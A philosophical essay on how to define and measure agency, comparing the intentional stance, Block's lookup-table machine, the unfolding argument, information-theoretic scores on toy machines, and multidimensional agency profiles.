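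Agents also pursue things other than survival. Pacific salmon find their way back to the river where they hatched, and then they spawn and die. Knowing the way home has negative survival value for the individual fish, although it helps the population persist. Learning the violin may not make a person any more likely to survive, so what they learned would not count, even though practising for years is a clear case of agency.

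An investigator could instead count progress towards any goal, but the same device's score can then vary widely with the goal chosen. A thermostat's reading of the room temperature is essential for keeping the room between 19 and 21 degrees, but it does nothing for the thermostat's own survival, since the device lasts just as long in a cold room. The thermostat's owner set the temperature goal, and some philosophers hold that an animal's goals, too, are only descriptions that an observer finds useful.

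## Whether internal states matter when the behaviour is the same

Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* is the best-known form of the view that whether a system has agency depends on how it is best described, rather than on its parts. Someone taking this stance treats a system as a rational agent and predicts what it will do from the beliefs and desires it ought to have. Dennett contrasts this with the physical stance, which relies on a system's materials and the laws of physics, and the design stance, which relies on what the system is for. Most people use the design stance to predict when an alarm clock will ring, without opening it.

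On this view, a system is an agent if the intentional stance predicts it well and no other stance does as well for the same effort. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg use Dennett's example of a falling stone. Newton's laws directly predict that the stone follows a parabola, but if we said that it wants to reach the ground, we would still have to explain why it takes that path.

The case for Dennett's view is strongest when very different systems do the same thing. For example, a chess player might leave a queen undefended against three opponents: a program that searches millions of positions, a neural network that reacts to the board, and a committee that votes on each move. If we assume that all three want to win, we can predict that they will take the queen. Someone who traced every signal inside them would make the same predictions with far more work, and might still not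 see why all three make the same move. A defender of Dennett can say that this similarity is an objective fact, even though it can't be found in any single component.

Internal measures such as compression scores and effective information also depend on how someone describes the system. If every score depends on a description, there is some reason to choose the description that predicts best.

### Agents and devices

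Orseau, McGill and Legg turned the comparison between stances into a calculation. A "device" hypothesis says which output follows each recent combination of inputs and outputs. An "agent" hypothesis names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it. The observer works out how probable the recorded outputs are under each kind of hypothesis, averaging over all the devices and all the goals under consideration. If the two kinds were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

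P(agent | record) = L_agent / (L_agent + L_device)

Here L_agent and L_device are the two average probabilities, or likelihoods. If they are 0.02 and 0.005, the probability that the system is an agent is 0.02/0.025 = 0.8. An observer who first thought that one system in ten was an agent would get about 0.31 from the same record.

They tested the method on a triangle that moved around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Each device hypothesis was a table with 24 rows, one for each combination of the triangle's last move and the kind of cell in front of it. The agent hypotheses had four possible goals, one for each balloon. The likelihoods they report give these odds:

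| Path of the triangle | Better explanation | Odds in its favour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Circles for 25 steps | device | more than 200 million to 1 |
| Straight to a balloon | agent | about 940 to 1 |
| To a distant balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | agent | about 98,000 to 1 |
| Random moves for 100 steps | device | about 12 to 1 |

The inefficient path favoured "agent" more strongly than the direct one, probably because it was longer and harder for simple devices to reproduce. In another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. For this same path, the odds favoured "device" by about a trillion to one when the agent hypotheses allowed only one goal per path, but favoured "agent" by hundreds of trillions to one when they allowed changes of goal.

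The result also depends on how the observer accounts for computation. If the device hypotheses include every possible program, some of those programs plan towards a goal. Describing such a planner takes only a fixed number of extra bits, so the evidence can favour the agent hypothesis only by a limited amount, however long the record is. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs for their running time. But this penalty would not apply to the planning in the agent hypothesis, so almost everything might then look like an agent. They propose an extra penalty on goals to compensate.

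The two thermostats that switch at the same moments must get the same probability, because the calculation uses only inputs and outputs. "Device" and "agent" are therefore labels for explanations, not claims about the mechanism.

### Frames of reference

Abel and colleagues defend their claim about frames of reference by arguing that each condition in the 2009 definition requires a choice that the system itself does not determine.

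An observer has to choose a set of causal variables as well as a boundary, and the choice of variables affects whether a system counts as the source of its own actions. A bird flapping its wings seems to be the source of its own movement, while a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball does not. But Abel and colleagues cite work by Kenton and colleagues in which the same method finds an agent with one set of variables and none with another.

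Goals are even harder to identify from behaviour, because any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A goal under which all outcomes are equally good fits any behaviour. To exclude such goals, an observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or for goals that help predict behaviour.

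The remaining choice is what counts as adapting. A program that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if any change in output counts, since its output changes with its input, but not if adapting means changing its response to a given input.

A train's speed depends on a frame of reference, but two people who both measure it relative to the ground must get the same number. Kagan and colleagues are therefore too quick to conclude that agency is a property of a perspective if it also depends on a frame of reference.

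However, physics also has a rule for converting a speed from one frame to another, and agency has no such rule. Abel and colleagues say they have not yet defined a frame mathematically or proved their claim. Without a conversion rule, two investigators who give a system different scores may be unable to tell whether they disagree about the system or only about the frame. This is a serious practical problem, but it doesn't show that agency must be independent of frames.

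Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, look for a position between the two. They separate a system's own large-scale variables, which it forms by compressing the details of its parts, from the variables an observer uses to describe it. They characterise agency by the gap between the state that a system's organisation anticipates and the state that follows, and by the gap between the system's own dynamics and the observer's model of them. In one of their examples, the gut bacterium *E. coli* responds to a rise in temperature by suppressing its genes for respiration, because warmth usually comes before a lack of oxygen. Bacteria can evolve to weaken this response if the pattern in their environment reverses, which suggests that the anticipation is a property of the bacterium and not just of an observer's description.

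The example is good, but the gap between system and observer shrinks whenever someone builds a better model of the system. If that gap is part of what agency is, a bacterium could lose agency just because a biologist modelled it better.

### Block's machine

The most famous argument for examining internal states is Ned Block's, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He argued that two systems could respond alike in every possible situation even if only one was intelligent.

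Block imagined programmers who list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which at least one side talks sense. A simple machine stores the list. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. It then finds the conversations that begin with those two lines and the judge's reply, and continues in the same way. The programmers could base the machine's lines on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine would respond sensibly to anything, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because the programmers had thought of every remark. He compared the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other.

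Block accepts that Martians with very different psychological mechanisms could be as intelligent as people. His argument requires only that one kind of internal process rules out intelligence. He also allows for paralysed people, who can't show their intelligence, by considering what a system has the capacity to do.

Ben-Yami disputes this diagnosis in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, the machine is not an example of how systems can behave identically but differ in intelligence.

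Block's argument is about intelligence and does not carry over unchanged to agency. The bacterium's rule for swimming amounts to a table with two rows, yet the bacterium is an agent under the 2009 definition. The parity machine is also a small table, with a row for each combination of its two states and two inputs. So if something disqualifies Block's machine from being an agent, it must be that the machine has a separate entry for every possible history, not that it looks up its answers.

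### The size of the table

A table of this kind for the parity machine would list the correct output for every sequence of inputs it might have received. There are two sequences of one bit, four of two bits, and so on. To cover up to 20 steps, the table needs

2 + 4 + … + 2²⁰ = 2²¹ − 2 = 2,097,150 entries

The parity machine does the same job with two states. A programmer could roughly halve the table by adding zeros to the front of every short sequence, since zeros don't affect the count. Block expected many such tricks to exist, but they only delay the problem, because each further step doubles the table. For 300 steps it would have about 4 × 10⁹⁰ entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

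Block's conversation machine is larger still. He considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and 100 sentences per hour, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations. Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) allows up to 10²⁰ bits of conversation before one person is convinced that another is conscious. He points out that a table of all such conversations would be finite, so a computer could in principle follow it, but the table would be far too large to fit in the observed universe.

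*Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) describes such tables as a way to replace almost all computing with memory. The size of the table shows how much computing a compact program has to do instead. Aaronson reports an argument along these lines against the philosopher John Searle, who denied that a program would understand anything just because it passed as human in conversation. According to this argument, a giant table would understand nothing, but no such table can exist, and explaining how a compact program could hold the same conversation would require abstract concepts and an ability to learn and reason.

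Aaronson finds this extremely interesting but is reluctant to endorse it, since it would mean a program was conscious *because* it was efficient. His own point is about whether a computer could pass such a test at all. He also notes that nobody can currently prove how much time or memory a program would need to pass, so the claim that any efficient program must contain rich internal machinery is plausible but unproven.

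Block anticipated the objection about size and replied that his machine only has to be logically possible. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, which a single possible counterexample refutes. A behaviourist could change the definition to require that a system respond sensibly without exponentially growing resources. But that condition concerns internal processing, so in Block's view the behaviourist would have conceded the argument. He added that human brains might also only postpone exponential growth for long enough, rather than avoid it.

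I think Block is right about the definition, but the size of the table still matters as evidence. If a machine the size of a wardrobe responds sensibly for an hour to whatever people say, we can be confident that it is not looking up its replies in a list of every possible conversation. An investigator can therefore disregard giant tables when using behaviour as evidence of agency, but not when claiming that agency is nothing more than behaviour.

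Requiring compactness also fails to exclude Block's other example, a computer that calculates the path of every particle in a person's body and uses the results to control a robot. The computer needs no more equipment to run for a decade than for an hour. Block thinks it would not be intelligent, since it only computes trajectories. This example is much less convincing than his lookup table. The simulation reproduces the organisation of the person's brain, so people who think internal organisation matters have a reason to count it as intelligent.

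### Does agent-like behaviour imply agent-like architecture?

One can ask where a lookup table's good answers came from, rather than whether the table could be an agent. Scott Garrabrant, who studies the mathematical foundations of agency, asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. By one rough definition, such an architecture has a model of the world, a goal, and a search for outputs that the model predicts will achieve the goal.

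Garrabrant did not regard a giant table as a direct counterexample, because producing a table that behaves like an agent may require an agent to fill it in. His longer conjecture therefore allows the architecture to be in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to someone's attention. The last case covers a program that prints every possible table, since something has to pick out the one that behaves like an agent.

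This fits Block's remark that the cleverness of his machine belongs to its programmers. Block also noted that the list could logically have arisen without programmers, but the chance is negligible even for small tables. Filling in the 2,097,150 entries by tossing a coin would match the parity machine with a probability of about 1 in 10⁶³¹,³⁰⁵. The conjecture can therefore hold with overwhelming probability even if exceptions are logically possible.

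Counting agents in a system's history weakens the conclusion. A thermostat and a printed train timetable both have agents in their histories, so finding one there does not tell an investigator whether the system itself is an agent. Bacteria raise a further difficulty because natural selection shaped them, not a designer. If natural selection counts as agent-like, almost every living thing passes the test. If it doesn't, a bacterium that behaves like an agent is a counterexample, unless its simple rule for swimming counts as a search.

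Garrabrant called the question badly specified and hoped that trying to make it true would clarify what its terms should mean. Alex Altair has tried to state it precisely enough to prove, and Alfred Harwood has looked at when one can rule out tables. The world-model theorem of Richens and colleagues is a partial answer for agents that can pursue many different goals.

Harwood argues that a program smaller than the number of inputs it might face cannot be just a table. Suppose a program has to give the square of the last digit of any whole number. It could find the last digit by arithmetic, then look up the square in a table with ten rows. Harwood counts this as computing the function, because the arithmetic captures something about the function and the program works for every number. A plain table of numbers and answers is finite, so it fails for any number past its last row.

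A finite table of a function's values and a program that computes the function behave alike only over a limited range of inputs. Harwood gives the example of two AI systems that perform equally well in training, one because it has learned to compute the best strategy and the other because it has learned a table. Knowing which is which helps to predict what each will do in new conditions. He adds that if two programs gave the same output for every conceivable input, there would be little interesting difference between them.

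AlphaGo's policy network has a few million weights, while Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so the network cannot be a lookup table with a row for each position. It must exploit regularities in the game, so it has internal structure that counting stored states would not reveal.

### The unfolding argument

Physical limits are a good objection to the giant table, but a poor one to a network without loops that has the same behaviour as a network with them. For a fixed number of steps, an engineer can remove a network's loops by making a copy of the network for each step and passing each copy's state to the next. The parity machine becomes a chain of 20 gates, one for each step. The chain's size grows in proportion to the running time, whereas the table's size doubles with every step.

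It might be possible to do this even for a small nervous system, using a separate copy of the network for each update. If each of the 302 nerve cells of *C. elegans* were a simple unit that updated 1,000 times a second, an hour of activity would need 3.6 million copies, or about 1.1 billion units. Some computer chips have more than 100 billion transistors.

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, use this possibility against theories of consciousness that depend on causal structure, such as integrated information theory. They appeal to theorems that networks with loops and networks without them can both approximate any relation between inputs and outputs. Their argument has four premises:

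1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements that are based on people's reports.
2. For any network with loops, there is a feed-forward network with the same inputs and outputs, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can tell such a pair apart without measuring their internal workings.
4. Investigators can't assume in advance that some internal activity indicates consciousness, because that is what they are trying to discover.

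Integrated information theory implies that a feed-forward network is never conscious. Suppose a surgeon replaced the part of someone's brain that processes sound with a feed-forward implant that sent the same signals to the rest of the brain. The person would still say that the rain sounded like music. Doerig and colleagues conclude that the theory is false if the person still hears consciously, and that it can't be tested scientifically if its defenders insist that the person doesn't.

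An engineer can raise a network's Φ, as well as lower it, without changing the network's behaviour. Doerig and colleagues show how to insert a component with very high Φ into a feed-forward network and then add units that undo its effect on the signal. This method can make the network's Φ as high as the engineer likes.

Defenders of the theory reject the premise about internal activity. *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), a blog post that summarises one defence, reports that they think it fair to use knowledge of the inside of a human brain when comparing a person with a black box. They also say the argument assumes a behaviourist or functionalist outlook from the start. Their complaint is reasonable, since doctors do look inside the brain, and a ban on using brain activity would create problems for almost every theory of consciousness.

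Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) answer in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* that the theory then undermines itself. It takes its axioms from people's reports of experience, but if consciousness can vary while everything a person says stays the same, we can't trust those reports. They conclude that the theory may be a good theory of something, but not of consciousness.

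### Which measures it damages

The unfolding argument affects a theory of agency differently because such a theory does not start from anyone's report of an experience. A researcher can define agency partly by internal organisation, then open a system and measure its Φ. The result is testable, but the system's behaviour within the chosen period cannot show that Φ was the right thing to measure.

We can test the other measures on three machines that all produce the parity machine's behaviour over 20 steps. One stores a single bit, another is the unfolded chain, and the third looks up its answers in the table, so it has to record all its inputs.

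| Construction | Main parts | Information the behaviour requires | Self-determination, A_4, at step 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-state machine | 1 gate and 1 stored bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Unfolded chain | 20 gates, each needed for one step | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Lookup table | 2,097,150 entries and a record of past inputs | 1 bit | 15 bits |

The required information is the same in every row. Unfolding also preserves self-determination, because A_4 doesn't depend on whether the same part or a new one holds the bit. But A_4 is highest for the lookup table, which has recorded 19 inputs by step 20, only four of which can be determined from the last four steps of the environment. A_4 is therefore unsuitable for anyone who examines internal states because they share Block's low opinion of the table.

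Unfolding affects the causal measures more. With the inputs held fixed, the chain has 19 bits of effective information instead of 1, because each of the first 19 gates passes its state to the next. Φ is 0 for both machines, but unfolding a larger network could reduce its Φ from a high value to 0.

A defender of these measures can reply that real agents have to be small and use little energy. Doerig and colleagues accept that feed-forward networks often need many more units than networks with loops, and suggest that this is why brains have loops. High Φ could then be a useful sign of agency in animals, whose bodies limit the size of their brains. It would be a much weaker sign in machines, whose designers can spend more on parts. Even among Albantakis's small evolved agents, some succeeded with loops between their hidden units and others without.

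The chain also stops working after its last gate, while the two-state machine can go on counting. Block would answer that people stop too, so a limited lifespan can't disqualify a system. But an investigator who has seen only 20 steps and wants to predict the next one has good reason to look inside the machine. Dennett's followers can accept this, since the investigator is using internal structure as evidence about behaviour that nobody has yet observed.

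## Thresholds, degrees and profiles

Even people who agree on one measure of internal states must still decide whether agency begins somewhere between a household thermostat, which stores one bit, and an animal, which stores vastly more. Some researchers think it begins at a real break, such as the first stored bit, the first feedback loop or the first rule that changes itself. Others think agency only comes in degrees, so any cut-off is a convention, like the voting age. Still others deny that there is a single scale and describe each system by a profile of several scores.

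A convincing break would have to be sharp, with no system halfway across it. It would also have to remain when someone describes a system's states differently, and mark a change in something that matters for agency.

### Candidates for a real break

The first stored bit separates behaviours that require one internal state from those that require more, but a very small change can take a system across this line. Suppose the coin flipper's coin lands heads with probability 0.5 if the previous input was 0, and 0.501 if it was 1. The behaviour now requires two states, and its statistical complexity jumps from 0 to 1 bit, the same as the parity machine's. Yet an observer would need about four million tosses to have a fair chance of noticing the difference.

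The break also depends on the time scale. A pulse takes about 5 nanoseconds to travel along a metre of cable. If one bit arrives per second, the cable just copies its input, but if one arrives every nanosecond, the cable holds about five bits. All physical devices take some time to respond, so they all have memory on a fine enough time scale.

Memory matters for agency because it lets a system respond to things that are no longer there. However, a lamp with a pull cord has memory, and AlphaGo's policy network doesn't. Computer scientists often don't require agents to have memory. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* describes Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's classification of agents into five kinds, the simplest of which follow fixed rules and respond only to what they currently perceive.

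A feedback loop lets a system correct its errors, which a timer can't do. But it is an easy requirement to meet, since even the float valve in a toilet cistern has a feedback loop. Whether a system contains a loop can also depend on how it is drawn. If a one-bit memory is built from two logic gates that feed into each other, a diagram of the gates shows a loop between them, but a diagram that treats the memory as one component doesn't. For any fixed number of steps, unfolding a network also removes its loops without changing its behaviour.

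A rule that changes itself seems more important than either, because learning depends on something like it. But anyone can rewrite a changing rule as a fixed rule with a larger state, and separating rules from states by how fast they change gives only a difference of degree. Kagan and colleagues, who treat a self-changing rule as necessary for agency, allow that there could be any number of higher orders of processing, since the recipe for changing a rule could itself change. They group all of these into Class III for simplicity. They would need a further argument for why agency becomes possible at the third order rather than the fourth.

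### Floors with degrees above them

A threshold can determine which systems are agents without determining how much agency each has. *A minimalist account of agency in physics* combines a threshold with degrees of agency in this way. It defines an agent as an information-processing system that models its surroundings and uses the model in later interactions. Sorting inputs into categories is enough to count as modelling. A thing without parts can't sort inputs, so there is an "agency threshold" between elementary and complex systems.

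Above the threshold, a more complex model makes a more complex agent. An investigator could start to measure a model's complexity by counting its elements, then the relations between pairs of elements, then those among three, and so on. The simplest agents only categorise. More complex ones have models that feed back into one another, and still more complex ones use stored patterns to interpret new inputs. The most complex agents simulate situations they have never encountered.

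Storing information is not enough to meet the threshold. The account compares its agents with a system imagined by the physicist James Hartle, which keeps its observations in a row of registers. At each step, a new observation enters the first register, the others move along one place and the oldest disappears. The delay line stores its past in the same way, but Hartle's system also builds a model from the registers and uses it to decide what to do. The delay line does neither, so it falls below the threshold despite its 20 bits. The parity machine is harder to classify, because it sorts its past into odd and even and uses the result at the next step.

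The account accepts that this threshold depends on how we describe the system. An atom can qualify if we treat it as a composition of particles, but not if we treat it as a single thing. Ants are agents at one scale and the anthill is an agent at another. The requirement to have parts also excludes very little, so the requirement to model has to exclude the remaining non-agents, and it may be too easy to meet. For example, a river sorts stones by size along its bed, and the sorted stones then affect how the water flows. It isn't obvious why this wouldn't count as a minimal model.

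*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* sets a much higher threshold by requiring five elements: a standing intent, perception of the current situation, an appraisal of what is significant, a constrained choice, and feedback that leads to revision. A system that lacks any of them is not an agent, however capable it is. But the elements may be only partially present, so someone has to decide for each one how partial it can be before it counts as absent.

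*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) separates whether an agent exists from how much agency it has. An agent exists if a system is stable enough to have an inside, an outside and a set of available actions. Its degree of agency is its empowerment, calculated using only the action sequences it can carry out. A system with one possible action has no agency, even if it appears active. A machine that follows an outside timetable can seem to choose if an investigator mistakes the timetable for the machine's own action. This is a useful check, but empowerment still measures a system's opportunities more than its internal states.

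### Vague borders and clear cases

People who think that agency comes only in degrees don't need to set a minimum threshold for it. Babcock and McShea, for example, let the degree of agency vary with the number and depth of the hierarchical structures inside a system. However, most people also use "agent" as a yes-or-no word, and the ancient sorites puzzle seems to show that such words cannot be applied consistently on a gradual scale.

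The sorites paradox is usually about removing grains of sand from a heap, but it also applies to internal states. If a cat is an agent, and removing one bit of internal state never turns an agent into a non-agent, then we can remove bits one at a time until we reach something that has no more internal state than a doorstop but is still an agent. We could also start with the doorstop, add one bit at a time, and conclude that the cat is not an agent.

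Philosophers disagree about what has gone wrong. Some think there is a sharp border but nobody can know where it is. Others hold that a statement containing a vague word is true only if it is true wherever one could reasonably draw the border. On this view, it is true that some removal makes the difference, but not true of any particular removal that it does. A third group says that the premise about single bits is slightly false, and that the error accumulates. If each of 1,000 removals makes "this is an agent" less true by a thousandth, the statement goes from completely true to completely false.

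All of these answers allow for clear cases. Noon is clearly day and midnight is clearly night, even though there is no exact moment when day becomes night. Likewise, the cat is clearly an agent if it meets every reasonable threshold for agency.

The premise that small changes make no difference is also less plausible for mechanisms than for heaps. Removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap, but cutting one wire can stop a thermostat from regulating temperature. A defender of real breaks can reject the premise, but must then explain which small changes matter and why.

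Ambiguity is a separate difficulty from vagueness. It is vague whether a town of 50,000 people is a city. But if one city has more people and another covers more land, it is ambiguous which is bigger, because size can mean population or area. A more precise threshold on either scale would not settle the question.

### The four machines compared

The measures of agency create the same ambiguity. This table lists the toy machines' scores. The inputs are random unless the measure requires fixed ones. The scores for Kolmogorov complexity and logical depth are for a million bits of output.

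| Measure | Copier | Parity machine | Delay line | Coin flipper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statistical complexity | 0 | 1 bit | 20 bits | 0 |
| Kolmogorov complexity, given the input | very low | very low | very low | about 1 million bits |
| Logical depth, given the input | about 1 million steps | about 1 million steps | about 1 million steps | about 1 million steps |
| Class of processing | I | III | II | I |
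| Self-determination, A_4 | 0 | 1 bit | 16 bits | 0 |
| Self-determination, A_20 | 0 | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Non-trivial closure, m = 4 | 0 | −1 bit | 3 bits | 0 |
| Effective information | 0 | 1 bit | 19 bits | 0 |
| Integrated information, Φ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Semantic information | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Empowerment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The delay line has the highest score in four rows, the parity machine in two and the coin flipper in one. In the other four rows, all the machines tie. The parity machine ranks first by class of processing and last by closure. Extending the record from four steps to 20 reverses the order of the parity machine and the delay line.

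Combining the rows would not settle how to rank the systems. If we added up the bits, the coin flipper would easily rank first because of its Kolmogorov complexity. If we counted the measures on which each system scores highest, the delay line would rank first, but largely because several measures count the same stored bits.

A few comparisons hold whatever weight each row gets. The delay line and the coin flipper never score below the copier. This is a weak result, though, because the coin flipper outscores the copier only in the row where noise raises the score.

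### What "twice the agency" could mean

Even if we chose a single row, we could not say that one system has twice as much agency as another. Whether such a comparison is meaningful depends on the type of scale. The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the different types in 1946. An *ordinal scale* gives only an order, as the classes of processing do. A *ratio scale* also has a unit and a true zero. A four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre one, whether we measure them in metres or feet. Temperature in degrees Celsius has a unit but no true zero, so a room at 20 degrees is not twice as hot as a room at 10. The ratio changes in Fahrenheit, where the same temperatures are 68 and 50.

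*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) rates AI systems on seven dimensions, each with numbered levels. For cognitive autonomy, a calculator is at level 0 because it does nothing without input. A chatbot that responds only to messages is at level 1, and a system that follows preset rules or schedules is at level 2. The numbers show the order of the levels, so adding them up can mislead. Suppose system A is at level 2 on one dimension and level 0 on another, while system B is at level 1 on both. Both total 2, but A would have the higher total if we numbered the same levels 0, 1 and 3 (3 to 2), and B would if we numbered them 0, 2 and 3 (4 to 3).

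Bits form a ratio scale for information, but not for agency. The delay line requires 20 times as many bits as the parity machine and 524,288 times as many states. Both ratios are correct, but treating either as a ratio of agency would require a reason to think that agency grows in proportion to bits, or to states.

"Twice as long" has a clear meaning partly because two equal planks laid end to end are twice as long as one. It is hard to find a similar way to add up agency. Two thermostats in separate houses store twice as many bits as one, but they don't form an agent with twice the agency. Without a way to add up agency, a score can at best show that one system has more of it than another.

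### Five features of intentional action

A profile reports each measure separately, which avoids the problem of combining them. In *The structure of intentional action*, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts take five features of intentional action from neuroscience and give each a measure from information theory. They want to say how intentional an action is without referring to mental states, and they compare this to how criminal courts assess levels of intent.

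| Feature | What the investigator calculates | Value for intentional action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conflict | uncertainty about the action once the latest events are known | high |
| Control | how much particular events made the chosen action less likely | several such events |
| Memory | information that past actions carry about the next one | positive |
| Endogeny | information that any single recent event adds about the action, given the previous action | close to zero |
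| Complexity | information about the action that events carry only in combination | strongly positive |

Control is the least familiar of these. Pandžić and colleagues give the example of someone on the way to work who notices a 20-dollar bill on the ground. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this person keeps walking 90% of the time in general but only 45% of the time when there is money on the ground. If they walk past the bill, the bill's contribution is log₂(0.45/0.9) = −1 bit, so they have resisted one bit of distraction.

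No single feature is enough to make an action intentional. Someone who throws a die to choose among many options has a high level of conflict, but that doesn't make the result intentional. An action is intentional to the extent that all five features have the right values, which places it in a region of a five-dimensional space. Pandžić and colleagues don't give numerical boundaries for this region.

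All five measures use only events and actions, so we can calculate them for the toy machines. With random inputs, and after the delay line's initial zeros have come out, the results are:

| Machine | Conflict | Control | Memory | Information from the latest event | Complexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copier | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |
| Parity machine | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
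| Delay line | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flipper | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The parity machine stands out for complexity, which seems right, since its output depends on all its inputs together. But the delay line and the coin flipper have identical profiles, because the formula for endogeny uses only the latest events. Every machine scores 0 for memory, even the two that need it to work, because their past outputs don't help predict the next one. A warning light that flashes on and off by itself would score 1 bit for memory. Adding dimensions to a profile therefore doesn't guarantee that it will show differences between internal states.

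Pandžić and colleagues have not yet tested the framework, but they list the results they expect for four kinds of artificial agent. They expect agents that learn a model of their environment to score higher on memory, endogeny and complexity than agents that learn without one. They also expect both random and reflex agents to score low on endogeny, but their formula supports this only for reflex agents, which fail its condition. A random agent meets the condition perfectly, because no event helps predict its action.

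### Profiles of abilities

Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, builds a profile from abilities instead of amounts of information. It has five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness: the system seeks certain states in many situations and maintains them when something disturbs it.
- Autonomy: it starts its own activity and, at higher levels, relies on learning more than on built-in knowledge.
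- Efficacy: it affects the world without needing someone else to act on its outputs.
- Planning: it makes decisions that depend on one another over long periods.
- Intentionality: it acts for reasons, which it can reflect on and then endorse or reject.

Dung argues that a system must have at least minimal goal-directedness to be an agent, since the other abilities in this profile are all ways of pursuing goals. Following Dennett, he counts a system as having goals if attributing them helps to predict what it does. A bacterium passes this test, but a pocket calculator fails because there is no state that it keeps seeking.

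Higher levels of goal-directedness depend on how a system chooses. A system can work out which action leads to the best outcome, or it can repeat actions that were rewarded before. Experimenters tell these apart in animals by making a reward less attractive. For example, they might train a rat to press a lever for food, then make it ill after it eats that food. If the rat presses less when it next has access to the lever, before pressing has brought it the food again, it was probably taking the value of the outcome into account. This behavioural test reveals something about the rat's internal organisation that watching the original lever-pressing would not.

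For Dung, A has more agency than B only if A is at least equal on every dimension and higher on at least one. By this rule, neither AlphaGo Zero's network nor a bacterium has more agency than the other. Reinforcement learning makes the network somewhat sensitive to steps whose benefits come later, which Dung counts as a minimal form of planning, but the network does nothing until someone gives it a position. The bacterium moves by itself but doesn't plan.

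The rule also leaves some easier comparisons undecided. People with locked-in syndrome can communicate only with their eyes, and Dung says they lack efficacy but score highly on every other dimension. A bacterium has some efficacy, so under his rule we can't say that a person with locked-in syndrome has more agency than a bacterium, though few people would doubt it. One could avoid this by accepting any ranking that holds under all reasonable weightings of the dimensions, but weighting requires measuring each dimension on more than an ordinal scale.

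Comparisons are more often undecided when the list of dimensions is longer. If the dimensions are independent and there are no ties, the chance that one of two randomly chosen systems is higher on every dimension is 1/4 with three dimensions, 1/16 with five and 1/64 with seven. Real dimensions are probably positively correlated, which would raise these chances, but adding a dimension can never settle a comparison in which each system is already higher on at least one.

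Researchers also choose different dimensions. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) uses three: how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues goals. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* uses seven, including social and creative agency. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) suggests that using dimensions may be better than looking for a canonical definition. Even if it is, the choice of dimensions can be as much a convention as the choice of a cut-off.

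In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) try to derive their comparisons from the organisation of living things. They start with a model of a self-producing system and delete relations from it. One organisation ranks above another if it has all the other's relations and at least one more. If each has a relation the other lacks, neither ranks above the other, which they regard as a substantive result, not a defect. On the main biological route, they distinguish self-maintenance, goal-directedness, agency and the ability to create new kinds of possibility. Agency requires a system to produce its own anticipations and act on them, so feedback fixed in advance by someone else is not enough.

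One measure that López-Díaz and Gershenson propose is how much knowing a system's internal variables improves predictions of its actions when its surroundings, history and viability are already known. This would be zero for any deterministic machine with a known starting state, as self-determination would be with a long enough record. They consider it a stronger test to disrupt the internal variables and see whether adaptive action suffers in new conditions.

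In the last of these accounts, *Understanding Agent Complexity Through Affordances*, Baker and Roberts (2025) compare agents by the range of affordances they can exploit. An affordance is an opportunity for action that the environment offers, as a branch offers a bird somewhere to perch. They distinguish cognitive from behavioural dimensions of affordances, because complex behaviour comes from the body and the environment as well as from cognition. They apply the framework to the worm *C. elegans* and to RHex, a six-legged robot.

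This approach does not count the thermostat's ten years of unused readings, because they open up no new actions. Baker and Roberts also accept that there is sometimes no answer to which of two agents is more complex. For example, the worm can find bacteria to eat and RHex can climb stairs, so neither one's range of actions includes the other's. Counting affordances would not obviously help, because climbing stairs could be one affordance or several, depending on how finely someone divides actions.

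### A threshold for action

People sometimes have to decide whether to treat a system as an agent before anyone has settled these questions. For example, a security team may have to decide whether to monitor an unfamiliar program as if it were pursuing a goal and might work around obstacles. The team can set a cut-off by weighing how bad it would be to mistake a non-agent for an agent against how bad it would be to miss a real one.

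Let p be the probability that the program is an agent. If wrongly denying agency costs D and wrongly granting it costs G, denying has an expected cost of pD and granting has an expected cost of (1 − p)G. Granting is cheaper if

p > G / (G + D)

If wrongly denying agency counts as a loss of 9 and wrongly granting it as a loss of 1, the cut-off probability is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. At a probability of 0.2, denying agency has an expected loss of 1.8 and granting it 0.8, so the team should watch the program. At 0.05, the expected losses are 0.45 and 0.95, so the team should not watch it.

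This threshold determines when the team should watch a program, not whether the program is an agent. Suppose the team has 1,000 programs, each with a 0.1 probability of being an agent. It should expect 100 agents and 900 non-agents. Watching them all would waste 900 units, and ignoring them all would lose 100 × 9 = 900 units, so the two policies are equally good. Just above the cut-off, the team should watch every program even though it expects nearly nine out of ten not to be agents.

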